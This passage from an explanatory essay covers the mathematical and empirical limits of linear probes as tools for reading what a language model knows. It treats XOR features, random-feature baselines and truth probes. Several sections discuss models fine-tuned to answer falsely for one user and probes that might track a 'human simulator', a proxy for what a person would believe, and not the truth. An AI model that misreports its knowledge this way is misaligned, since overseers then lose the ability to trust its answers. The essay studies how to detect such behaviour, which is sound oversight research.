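Parity, or whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, has order n, the highest possible. To prove this, they suppose that some weighted sum decides parity. Rearranging the bits doesn't change their parity, so averaging the sum over all rearrangements gives another sum that also decides parity and depends only on m, the number of ones. If no test depends on more than k bits, this averaged sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, parity alternates between even and odd, so the polynomial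 has to change sign n times. A polynomial of degree k changes sign at most k times, so k must be at least n.

For three bits, the equivalent of the XOR identity is

a ⊕ b ⊕ c = a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc

The parity of 20 bits, written as a polynomial in those bits, has more than a million terms, and the coefficient of the product of all 20 is −524,288. A probe could compute the parity of 20 separately stored bits only if the network had already produced something close to the answer.

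Minsky and Papert also prove a theorem about conclusions that build on other conclusions. With three groups of cues, A, B and C, one weighted sum can test whether more cues from A than from C are present, and another can test the same for B and C. But the order of the combined question, whether both are true, grows without limit as the groups get larger. No linear probe can answer it in all cases if the network has stored only the cues, but a probe can answer it with one addition if the network has computed both comparisons and stored the results as two bits.

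These limits extend the argument that a probe's success on a hard question shows the network did the work, because a weighted sum can also fail at questions that need little computation. Anyone can find the parity of 20 bits by going through them one at a time. Minsky and Papert also considered whether a figure drawn on a grid is all in one piece. The order of this property has no upper limit as the grid grows, yet a step-by-step procedure can decide it with very little memory. If a linear probe answers such a question correctly for every combination of inputs, the network must have done the part that a weighted sum can't do. This conclusion doesn't depend on the unproven assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

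### How many labellings can a probe fit?

The limits so far concern facts that the activations store separately. Another limit depends only on the number of training inputs and the number of activations. In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Consider any labelling of the existing points that some boundary reproduces. If one of its boundaries can pass through the new point, a slight nudge will put the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so if C(p, N) is the number of separable labellings of p points in N dimensions, then

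C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

The solution is twice the sum of the first N binomial coefficients for p − 1:

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

The formula counts only boundaries through the origin. A probe's constant term lets the boundary move away from the origin. This term acts like an extra activation that always equals 1, so N is d + 1 for a probe on d activations. The formula also assumes that the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane.

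In two dimensions, a linear probe can produce all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two it can't produce are XOR and its opposite.

A linear probe on d activations can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. The share of labellings it can fit falls to exactly half at twice that many points and tends to zero as more are added, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out. With 4,096 activations, a probe can fit any labels on 4,097 inputs, half of all labellings of 8,194, and fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ labellings of 10,000. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) adds that a probe can fit fewer labellings if the points are not in general position. This dependence on the number of activations is one reason why reducing them to ten numbers before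 probing limits memorisation so effectively.

A linear probe can therefore score perfectly on its training set even when the labels have nothing to do with the sentences or the network. Suppose researchers label 4,000 sentences by tossing a coin and fit a probe to 4,096 activations from each sentence. If the activation vectors are in general position, the probe will get all 4,000 labels right. On new sentences with new coin tosses, it will be right about half the time. This is why a probe must also be accurate on new inputs, although this check is weaker when words from the training set recur, as they did in the control tasks.

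Cover's result thus gives no reason to distrust a high score on new inputs. But the probe that adds up three cues of theft also scores 96.4% on new cases, because it has learned a real relation between the cues and theft. Testing on new inputs therefore detects a probe that has memorised its labels, but not one that has learned to infer them.

### What remains of soundness

Soundness is false as a general claim about linear probes. The three-cue probe is a counterexample, and it doesn't depend on overfitting, bad labels or an unusual network. A linear probe's answer is always a threshold on a weighted sum of quantities that the network has computed. If the answer requires an interaction between facts, that interaction must already be among those quantities, but the probe may weigh the evidence itself.

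This guarantee rules out a large share of possible inferences. Cover's formula implies that a linear probe can compute at most 128 of the 256 yes-or-no functions of three stored bits, 3,882 of the 65,536 functions of four bits, and about one in 10,000 of the functions of five. But people use probes for questions such as whether a diamond is missing, a review is favourable or a statement is false. Separate signs often add up to an answer to these questions, so a weighted sum is well suited to them. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the questions the vault's owner most wants to ask.

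For a particular question, we may get a stronger guarantee by calculating the highest accuracy a weighted sum of the available evidence could reach. In the vault, no rule based only on the three cues can be right more than 96.4% of the time, because about one theft in ten leaves fewer than two of them. If a linear probe reached 99% on new cases, adding up those cues couldn't explain its score, so the predictor must have represented something more. The login-protocol experiment made the same kind of comparison, using the accuracy limit for methods that ignore the order of events. But such a limit accounts only for the evidence someone thought to include, and a large network may represent many other cues that a probe could add up.

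## Can a linear probe read a fact that the network never uses?

When an answer depends on how two facts interact, a linear probe can give it only if the network has already combined them. That combination may serve no purpose. Neurons are nonlinear, and each one responds to many features at once, so a layer combines facts in many ways that later layers don't use. A fact is an *incidental feature* if a probe can read it from the activations even though the network neither learned it for a purpose nor uses it.

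### What random neurons make readable

Take the vault with two locks, where exactly one turned key means a break-in. Suppose a layer stores a and b, each equal to 1 if its key has turned, and also contains a neuron with random weights that applies the ReLU to 0.9a + 0.7b − 0.8. This neuron outputs 0.1 when only the first key has turned, 0.8 when both have, and 0 otherwise. Call its output n. A linear probe can then compute

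1.29a + b − 2.86n

which is 1 when exactly one key has turned and 0 in the other two cases (up to rounding). The probe detects every break-in, although nobody chose the neuron's weights for that. Almost any neuron would do, as long as its response to both keys differs from the sum of its responses to each.

A theorem that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007 extends this far beyond two bits. Informally, a weighted sum of the outputs of enough random neurons can approximate almost any sufficiently smooth function of the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply the theorem to probes, and the core of their proof is short. Let ψ(x) be the output of one random neuron on input x. Suppose the fact z equals an average over all the random neurons that one might draw, each with its own weight β:

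z(x) = average of β · ψ(x)

A layer with d random neurons is a sample from this population. A probe that gives each neuron its own β, divided by d, computes the sample average, much as an opinion poll does. Its mean squared error, averaged over random draws of the layer, is at most

K²R² / d

where K is the largest output a neuron can give and R² is the average of β². If K is 1 and R is 3, then 900 neurons bring the bound down to 0.01, and doubling the width halves it again. The researchers don't have to know β, because training on enough labelled examples will find weights that do at least as well.

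The condition on z matters because R is moderate for functions that vary gently with the input but can be extremely large for functions such as the parity of many bits. Random neurons therefore make many facts of the first kind readable, but they don't make facts like parity any easier to read.

This creates a problem for the restriction to linear probes. Suppose a researcher builds a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of random weights and trains only the final weighted sum. Everyone would agree that this probe can make inferences of its own. But if the same random layer belongs to the network, the weighted sum alone is a linear probe, and its answers look like things the network has worked out. The computation is the same in both cases, and the only difference is where the researcher draws the boundary between network and probe.

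### How wide does a random layer have to be?

The theorem concerns the limit of very wide layers, so Kutluozen and colleagues simulated networks of ordinary width. Every input depended on two facts, each a number between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 cosine waves with random frequencies scrambled the facts into 256 values, which were the network's only input. The scrambling is itself a layer of random features, so the simulation favours linear decoding twice over. One version of the network kept its random starting weights. Two others learned to output the facts through a linear readout, one of them with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

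The probe's score was R², the share of the variation in a fact that its answers account for. R² is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average. On the random network, R² rose smoothly with width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, it was impossible to tell from the score whether a network had learned to report the two facts or had learned nothing.

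The authors then tried three further tests. The first reverses the probe and predicts the activations from the facts. Suppose a layer stores two facts exactly and also holds 98 unrelated numbers that vary just as much. A probe recovers the facts perfectly, but the facts explain only 2% of the variation in the activations. The second test examines the leading directions, the ones along which the activations vary most, and measures how much of the variation there is a linear function of the facts. The third applies the probe to conditions outside its training set. In the simulation the probe trained on pairs of facts near the centre of their range and had to answer for pairs further out. At a width of 1,024 the results were:

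| Network | Facts from activations | Activations from facts | Share in the top two directions | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.996 |
| Random | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.892 |

The first column doesn't distinguish the networks, but the next two separate them clearly. The last column separates them less well, because even a probe on random neurons extrapolates fairly accurately at this width. A variant of the second test gives the top two directions equal weight, however much the activations vary along them. The random network scores 0.71 on this variant at this width, compared with 0.31 at a width of 64, so the variant is much worse at telling the networks apart in wide layers.

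Weight decay made a large difference to the trained networks because it penalises large weights. The readout needs large weights to recover a fact that lies along a direction in which the activations barely vary, so the penalty pushes the facts into the leading directions. Both trained networks use the two facts, since reporting them is all they do. A score of 0.786 instead of 0.996 therefore reflects only how much else varies in the layer. The tests measure how prominent a fact is in the activations, not whether the network uses it.

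### Trained and untrained vision models

The authors next examined six pretrained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. The images were drawings of four people and two animals, 10,000 in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style, with the same layouts in both. The probes had to recover twelve numbers, the horizontal position and depth of each figure. For comparison the authors probed the same architectures with fresh random weights. They also ran ResNet-50, which is not a transformer. DINOv3-B/16, the transformer they studied most closely, gave these results alongside it:

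| Network | Facts from activations (R²) | Activations from facts (R²) | Leading directions (R²) | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, trained | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3-B/16, untrained | 0.66 | 0.023 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.220 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Training raised the transformer's ordinary probe score by less than half and its reverse score about eightfold, to 0.188, which is still low. Twelve facts can account for at most the variation along the twelve leading directions, and the trained transformer reached about 31% of that maximum, compared with 4% for the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks fall between two extremes, a layer organised around the facts and a rich random mixture from which the facts happen to be readable. Among three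 sizes of DINOv3, positions could be decoded more accurately from the largest model than from the smallest (0.914 against 0.855), but they accounted for a smaller share of its variation (0.169 against 0.257).

ResNet-50 is harder to fit into this picture, because the untrained version did slightly better than the trained one on the ordinary probe and clearly better when the style changed. The authors leave it out of their tallies because some of its layers rely on statistics that they could have calibrated only by showing the network images. But the result is consistent with another in their appendix, where a linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, recovers the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than a probe on any of the networks. The positions are therefore linearly decodable before any network processes the image, and the transformer's probe score of 0.91 shows only that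 it preserved most of what was already readable.

An earlier version of the benchmark, which consisted of drawings of a single smiley face, shows more clearly what training adds. Probes on the untrained transformer matched those on the trained one for the position and size of the face and the colour of the skin, with an R² above 0.85. For the shape of the eyes and mouth and the colour of the eyes, they reached at most 0.23, while probes on the trained transformer reached between 0.67 and 0.99. A linear probe can therefore read large, simple properties of the image from a network with random weights, but small details seem to need training.

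The fairness of this kind of baseline depends on how its probe is fitted. The untrained transformer scored only 0.33 at first, when every probe had the same penalty on large weights. Its activations vary much less than the trained network's, so its probe needs larger weights, which the penalty restricts more heavily. Choosing the penalty separately for each network doubled the score to 0.66.

The reverse test can also mislead, because an untrained network can score higher than a trained one. On two standard sets of very simple images, dSprites and 3D Shapes, the facts explained 9% and 11% of the variation in the trained transformer, but 61% and 67% in the untrained one. Position and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels of such images, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves that variation. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned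 the facts, although a low score does rule out that they dominate the layer. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses, the trained models again scored higher, at 28% to 36% of the ceiling against 7% to 11% for the untrained ones.

These tests help less with the vault than they seem to. A network that tracks thousands of features will give each one a tiny share of its variation, including the ones it depends on. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their first two tests undervalue facts stored along low-variance directions. The diamond's presence could be one of those facts. Transfer to new conditions is more relevant, because the owner needs the probe to work in situations that nobody has labelled.

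### Exclusive-ors in a language model

During a dispute over unsupervised truth probes, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that if a model represents two features linearly, it may also represent their exclusive-or (XOR) linearly, even without an obvious use for it. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought this was absurd, and in January 2024 he looked for such incidental features in a trained language model to try to refute it.

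Marks used about 3,000 statements on the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Every statement then had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained the word "not", and whether it was true. The XOR of the first two is 1 for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones, a distinction no reader would care about. Marks recorded the 5,120 activations in the 14th layer of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest.

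If the activations had stored the two properties separately, the best possible accuracy on their XOR would have been 75%. The probes were perfect or nearly perfect on this XOR and every other one Marks tried. They also succeeded on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", where the XOR of the two words is even less likely to matter. Marks concluded that Shah was right.

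Averaging the activations over all statements with each combination of the two properties gives four points. If each property adds its own vector to the activations regardless of the other property, the four points form a parallelogram. No flat boundary can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear probe can't read the XOR. But if "Alice" and "not" together move the fourth corner out of the plane of the other three, a linear probe can read it. Even a small displacement is enough, provided that it is large compared with the scatter of individual statements around each corner.

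One of Marks's variations supports this account. Marks subtracted the average activations of the negated statements from the activations of each negated statement, and did the same for the plain ones. A probe could then no longer detect which statements contained "not", but it could still read the XORs. This is possible only if the vector that "Alice" adds changes when the statement contains "not".

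The effect isn't universal. Another researcher tested probes on a different model, using the XOR of the name and the sentiment of a product review. The probes read each property with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR. Others found that in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Both reports are informal, and the first is labeled preliminary.

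There is also a mathematical limit on how many XORs linear probes can read from a layer. A model with n independent yes-or-no features has about 2ⁿ XORs, counting those of three or more features, and one reader of Marks's results showed that they can't all be linearly decodable. A table of these XORs would have a row for every combination of the n features and a column for every XOR, with +1 or −1 in each cell. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes can reproduce the whole table only if the number of activations, plus one for the constant, is at least 2^(n/2). A layer with 5,120 activations has too few once n reaches 25. Large models surely track more than 24 features, so they can make only some of the XORs readable. XORs of pairs are the most likely to be readable, because there are far fewer of them.

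### By-product or useful computation?

The simplest explanation, based on the random-features theorem, is that the XORs are an accident of passing the features through many nonlinear layers. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but preserves the overall statistics of its weights. Probes could still tell Alice's statements from Bob's and detect the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two no longer exceeded 75%.

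This need not contradict the theorem, which guarantees success only in layers that are wide enough. A layer with 5,120 independent inputs has about 13 million pairs of them, too many for 5,120 activations to give each pair an independent direction. Ten inputs form only 45 pairs, and the same layer can easily give each of those its own direction. An informal experiment with small random networks fits this explanation. Linear probes failed on XOR when each input feature occurred once and succeeded when the input contained many copies of the same few features. Trained language models do store features redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

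Marks gave the most weight to the idea that the XORs are by-products of other, useful computation. For example, it is useful for a model to detect that a first name is Michael and a last name is Jordan, because together they identify a basketball player. Once the model has a neuron for that combination, a probe can also read the XOR of the two features. Combining "Alice" with "not" isn't useful in this way, but the model may have many features that are each slightly correlated with that combination, and a probe can add them up. Marks was uneasy about this explanation too, because it has to explain why probes are nearly perfectly accurate on pairs of features chosen at random.

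A reply to Marks described a more mechanical version of the by-product idea. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another, have a limited amount of attention to distribute. If the same head carries both "Alice" and "not" to the full stop, each will arrive slightly weaker when the other is present. This interference would bend the parallelogram even if the network had no feature that stands for the combination.

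Some XORs are useful, though. For example, whether a statement is true is the XOR of whether it is negated and whether the claim inside it is true. Shah suggested that a model might take the XOR of all sorts of features with "not" and use only some of the results. Another reply suggested that early layers might compute many arbitrary combinations, because they have no information about which ones will be useful, and that later layers would use only some of them. Shah expected both by-products and useful computation to play a part. The by-product explanation seems more likely for the XOR of "true" and "banana".

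A toy model has since shown that such by-products do arise. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network that learns to compute "and" for every pair of its inputs. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a forum post on the same task, notes that the trained network differs in important ways from the sparse construction theorists had used to show the task is solvable. The learned circuit is dense, with each neuron taking part in many pairs. The network is never trained to compute XOR, but linear probes can read XOR from it because the circuit that computes "and" also provides what XOR requires.

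### Why probes generalise in spite of this

If networks linearly represent the XORs of arbitrary features, ordinary probes should generalize poorly. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect feature a, and feature b is absent from all their training data. In that data a and a ⊕ b are always equal, so the probe will use both. When b is present, a ⊕ b is the opposite of a. If the two directions are equally strong, they cancel, and the probe does no better than chance. To prevent this, the training data would have to vary in every feature the model represents, including those unrelated to the question.

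In practice, probes often work on statements that differ from their training data. Marks trained a probe for truth on Alice's statements, and it worked well on Bob's. It transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

A likely reason is that the XOR directions are weak. In Marks's data, the word "not" and the name accounted for the first and third most variable directions of the activations, while their XOR became visible only beyond the fifth. Suppose the direction for a is twice as strong as the one for a ⊕ b. A probe that separates the training data with the widest margin weights each direction in proportion to its strength, so its score is proportional to 1 + 0.25 when b is absent. When b is present, a ⊕ b flips relative to a and the score drops to 1 − 0.25, so the probe is less confident but still right.

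*Compressed Computation* gives a similar explanation for its toy model, where the weights that read an XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as the weights that read one of the original features. A penalty on squared weights is therefore nearly six times as large for the XOR, so a probe that could use either will tend to read the original feature. This is somewhat reassuring for users of linear probes, but it comes from the penalty and the geometry of the layer, not from linearity alone.

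A newer paper, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), appears to contradict Marks. It found that XOR required a quadratic probe, which can multiply two quantities together, in every layer it tested of two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. The XOR of three features required products of three quantities. However, these probes received only the scores of simpler linear probes, one for each basic feature, and those scores omit any small displacement of the fourth corner. The experiment confirms that a linear probe cannot recover an XOR from the separate scores for its parts, but it does not show whether the full activations of these models contain the XOR.

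### What is left of the work argument

According to the work argument, if a probe correctly answers a question that takes a lot of computation, the network must have done most of that computation. The argument doesn't depend on why the network did it, so it applies even if the computation was accidental.

A probe is very unlikely to answer a very hard question by accident. Random layers of a few thousand neurons are easy to build, so if a weighted sum of one layer's outputs could reveal the remainder of a large number's smaller prime factor, nobody would need a trained network to find it. A trained network could produce such an answer as a by-product, but only if it had already done nearly all of the work for some other purpose. A probe's success on a hard question is therefore still good evidence that training built the relevant computation.

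On easier questions, a correct answer can come from the probe's own arithmetic, from an accidental combination in the network, or from something the network learned to compute. Researchers usually separate the last of these from the other two by probing an untrained copy of the network. Untrained language models preserve a lot of information about which words are present, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-2. Marks's shuffled model preserved the name and the word "not", but it didn't preserve whether the statements were true. A probe for truth that works on the trained model and fails on the shuffled one must depend on something the model gained in training.

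The same comparison fails on XOR, however. A probe can read the XOR of "Alice" and "not" from the trained model but not from the shuffled one, so the comparison counts it as something the model learned, even though the model probably doesn't use it. Comparing against an untrained copy can reveal accidental effects of the architecture, but not accidental by-products of training, which may well be more common in large models.

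### Does the network know an incidental feature?

A probe can read a fact from a network without the network knowing it, just as a person can count a tree's rings to find its age without the tree knowing how old it is. Under the criteria of Christiano and colleagues, a feature has to help the network with its own task, and the XOR of "true" and "banana" almost certainly doesn't. As Lee and colleagues formulate it, the linear representation hypothesis, in both its strong and weak versions, is also a claim about the features that networks use, so finding that a probe can read something is not yet evidence for it.

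The vault's owner only needs to know whether the diamond is safe, so a probe that reads an incidental feature is good enough as long as that feature remains accurate. When a network uses a feature, errors in it make the network's predictions worse, so training keeps correcting them across the whole range of inputs. Training doesn't correct an incidental feature in this way, so the feature can fail on unfamiliar inputs or disappear after further training without affecting the network's performance. The only way to find out which kind of feature a probe has found is to alter the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

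Incidental features also make human simulators easier to build, even if the predictor has no model of what people believe. If the predictor represents what the camera shows, its layers will probably also contain accidental combinations of those visible cues. A weighted sum of the separate cues can only approximate reasoning that has more than one stage, which includes many of the ways a person might think about a theft. A linear probe that also uses the combinations can imitate such reasoning much more closely.

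## Do linear probes for truth read what a language model believes?

A linear probe can mathematically be either a direct translator or a human simulator, so only experiments can show which one training tends to produce. Language models are convenient to test because their output often conflicts with information in their activations. A probe for truth should recover that information even when the output is false.

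Many researchers call this information the model's knowledge or belief, but they have no agreed definition of either. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a representation that matches people's judgement where they are confident, is useful to the model or for other tasks, and stays the same when the statement is rephrased.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. Bob's errors follow a fixed rule in each set. For addition, he accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 12 + 25 = 47. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

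A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to read either the truth or the model's output, so Mallen and colleagues tested their probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false case above every true one.

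A probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts set the floor, with an AUROC of 0.53 when judged against the truth. A probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's prompts set the ceiling, at 0.89. The best of the seven methods recovered 89% of the gap between them, for an AUROC of about 0.85. It used logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe to labels, on activations from two copies of each prompt, one for each possible answer. With a single copy, logistic regression recovered 81% of the gap.

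These figures come from a carefully chosen layer. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. Even in the last layer, probes trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts could recover the truth on hard questions with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. A linear probe could therefore read either the truth or the upcoming output from the last layer, and training on Alice's prompts did not favor one over the other. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing, on prompts like those in training, was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but it works only if the truth becomes readable in an earlier layer than the output does.

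### From easy questions to hard ones

The owner of the vault can label only situations that people understand. To imitate this limit, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The hard arithmetic questions had larger numbers, and the hard geography questions were about smaller cities. The best method still reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

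This counts against the possibility that reporters learn to answer easy questions by themselves, because such reporters would have no source for the answers to harder ones. One set of questions asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. A probe trained on well-known cities can't have learned the location of a small town it never encountered, yet the best method recovered 92% of the gap on small towns, so the locations must have come from the model. Another set asks whether one number is the square of another, which a weighted sum of digits can't determine for large numbers. (Shortcuts exist, such as checking for a final 2, 3, 7 or 8, which no square has, but they would miss most of the wrong results in the data.) Here the floor was 0.26 and the ceiling 0.82, and the probe recovered 75% of the gap.

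By contrast, even the ceiling was only 0.60 on the hard questions in modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. The models had apparently not worked out the answers, or at least had not stored them in linear form, and a linear probe could not do the arithmetic itself even when trained on correct labels.

So the probes mostly read what the model knows. But Alice's and Bob's rules were easier to tell apart in training than the two reporters in the vault. Whenever Alice and Bob disagree about a training question, the label matches Alice's answer, so a probe that followed Bob's rule would have been penalized. The vault owner's labels never contradict what a person would believe, because a person supplied them. A closer imitation of the vault would train only on questions where Alice and Bob agree. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't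 cover a related case, in which a model might always use a mechanism that departs from the truth only on questions nobody can check.

### Looking for truth without labels

If training on human labels favors a human simulator, one remedy is to train the probe without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed one such method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

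For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the method gives the model two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". A linear probe with a sigmoid turns the activations from each text into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training then minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. Nothing in the formula refers to the right answer.

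The two texts also differ in their last word, and a probe that only detected "Yes" would have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. The formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means true, so they reported the accuracy of the better choice.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment to balance the two options, and 83.7% for linear probes trained with labels. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews also worked on other tasks, averaging 71.8%. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy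 went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to have found knowledge that the model had but its answers didn't show, although a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA more than it misled it.

### Why the loss can't pick out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't favor truth over other properties. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, the probe only has to answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because it depends on the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is always 0.

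The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can be one of them. A linear probe would have to give opposite answers to the "Yes" and "No" texts, so it would have to read the exclusive-or of the property and the final word from the activations. This is why Shah, who co-wrote the proof, and Marks argued about exclusive-ors.

This problem arises in practice. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews, and ended each prompt at random with either "Banana" or "Shed". Contrast-consistent search's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. They trained 50 probes from different random starting weights, and many of these distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Simpler methods, which look for clusters or for the direction of greatest variation, also found the random word.

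Inserting "Banana" is unrealistic, so the other experiments used opinions. In one, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This need not mean that the model represented what Alice believed, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes could be detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred in both Alice's opinion and the proposed answer.

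That explanation fits their third case less easily. The model had to name the topic of a text, and the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the linear probes from contrast-consistent search nevertheless gave the wrong answer she would have given on texts about companies, but did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right topic. A linear probe that infers the answer of a character with mistaken views is uncomfortably close to a human simulator.

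Linear probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the review's sentiment was readable from the same activations in which the other methods found "Banana" or Alice's opinion. Restricting a probe to a weighted sum limited what it could compute from the layer's features, but didn't stop it from finding any of these features. Labels determined which one a probe found, and without labels the methods found the most prominent one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

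Burns has argued that few enough features would behave like truth that one could list them and choose among them. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs would be roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't separate them from the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues' position seems stronger, although their experiments used characters that the prompt made conspicuous.

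Mallen and colleagues also found a practical problem with contrast-consistent search when they tested it on the quirky models. It recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, and it had the advantage of rarely following the model's output. But the reason to use a method without labels is that it can be trained on hard questions too, and when they did this, the figure fell to 15%.

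### Does a probe find more than the model's own answers contain?

More recent work uses labels again and measures how much a linear probe adds to what the model's output reveals. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model would write the answer or would call it true when asked, or internal, here from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. The model counts as having hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks a larger share of pairs correctly than any external score does.

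For example, they asked Gemma 2 which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. There were two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put the correct one first in three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

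The probe's score exceeded the best outside score by an average of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe may have an unfair advantage, because it learned from about 2,000 labelled questions and the outside scores had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the training data, and trained mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to recognise correct answers rather than supply facts itself. The probe therefore can't simply have memorised the tested answers, but it could still have learned what correct answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like. A weighted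 sum could do this by adding up signs that an answer is too vague or of the wrong type. A fair test would compare the probe with another trained classifier that has no access to the model.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made such a comparison with models that had to write the conclusion of a logical argument. A classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than probes on the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818). The models often failed by writing easily spotted fragments. Gekhman and colleagues used short names as answers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to *Inside-Out*, but it shows that a good probe score proves little when visible features of an answer reveal whether it is correct.

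Villuri and colleagues also designed a test in which the answer's appearance can't help. The model reads some premises and a conclusion and says whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions contain one change that makes them invalid. Its choice depends on the difference between the scores that its last layer gives to "yes" and "no". This difference is a weighted sum of the final activations, so the model has a linear probe of its own for the question. They compared it with one trained on other logical structures:

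| Model | Correct answers | Model's own yes–no score (AUROC) | Trained linear probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
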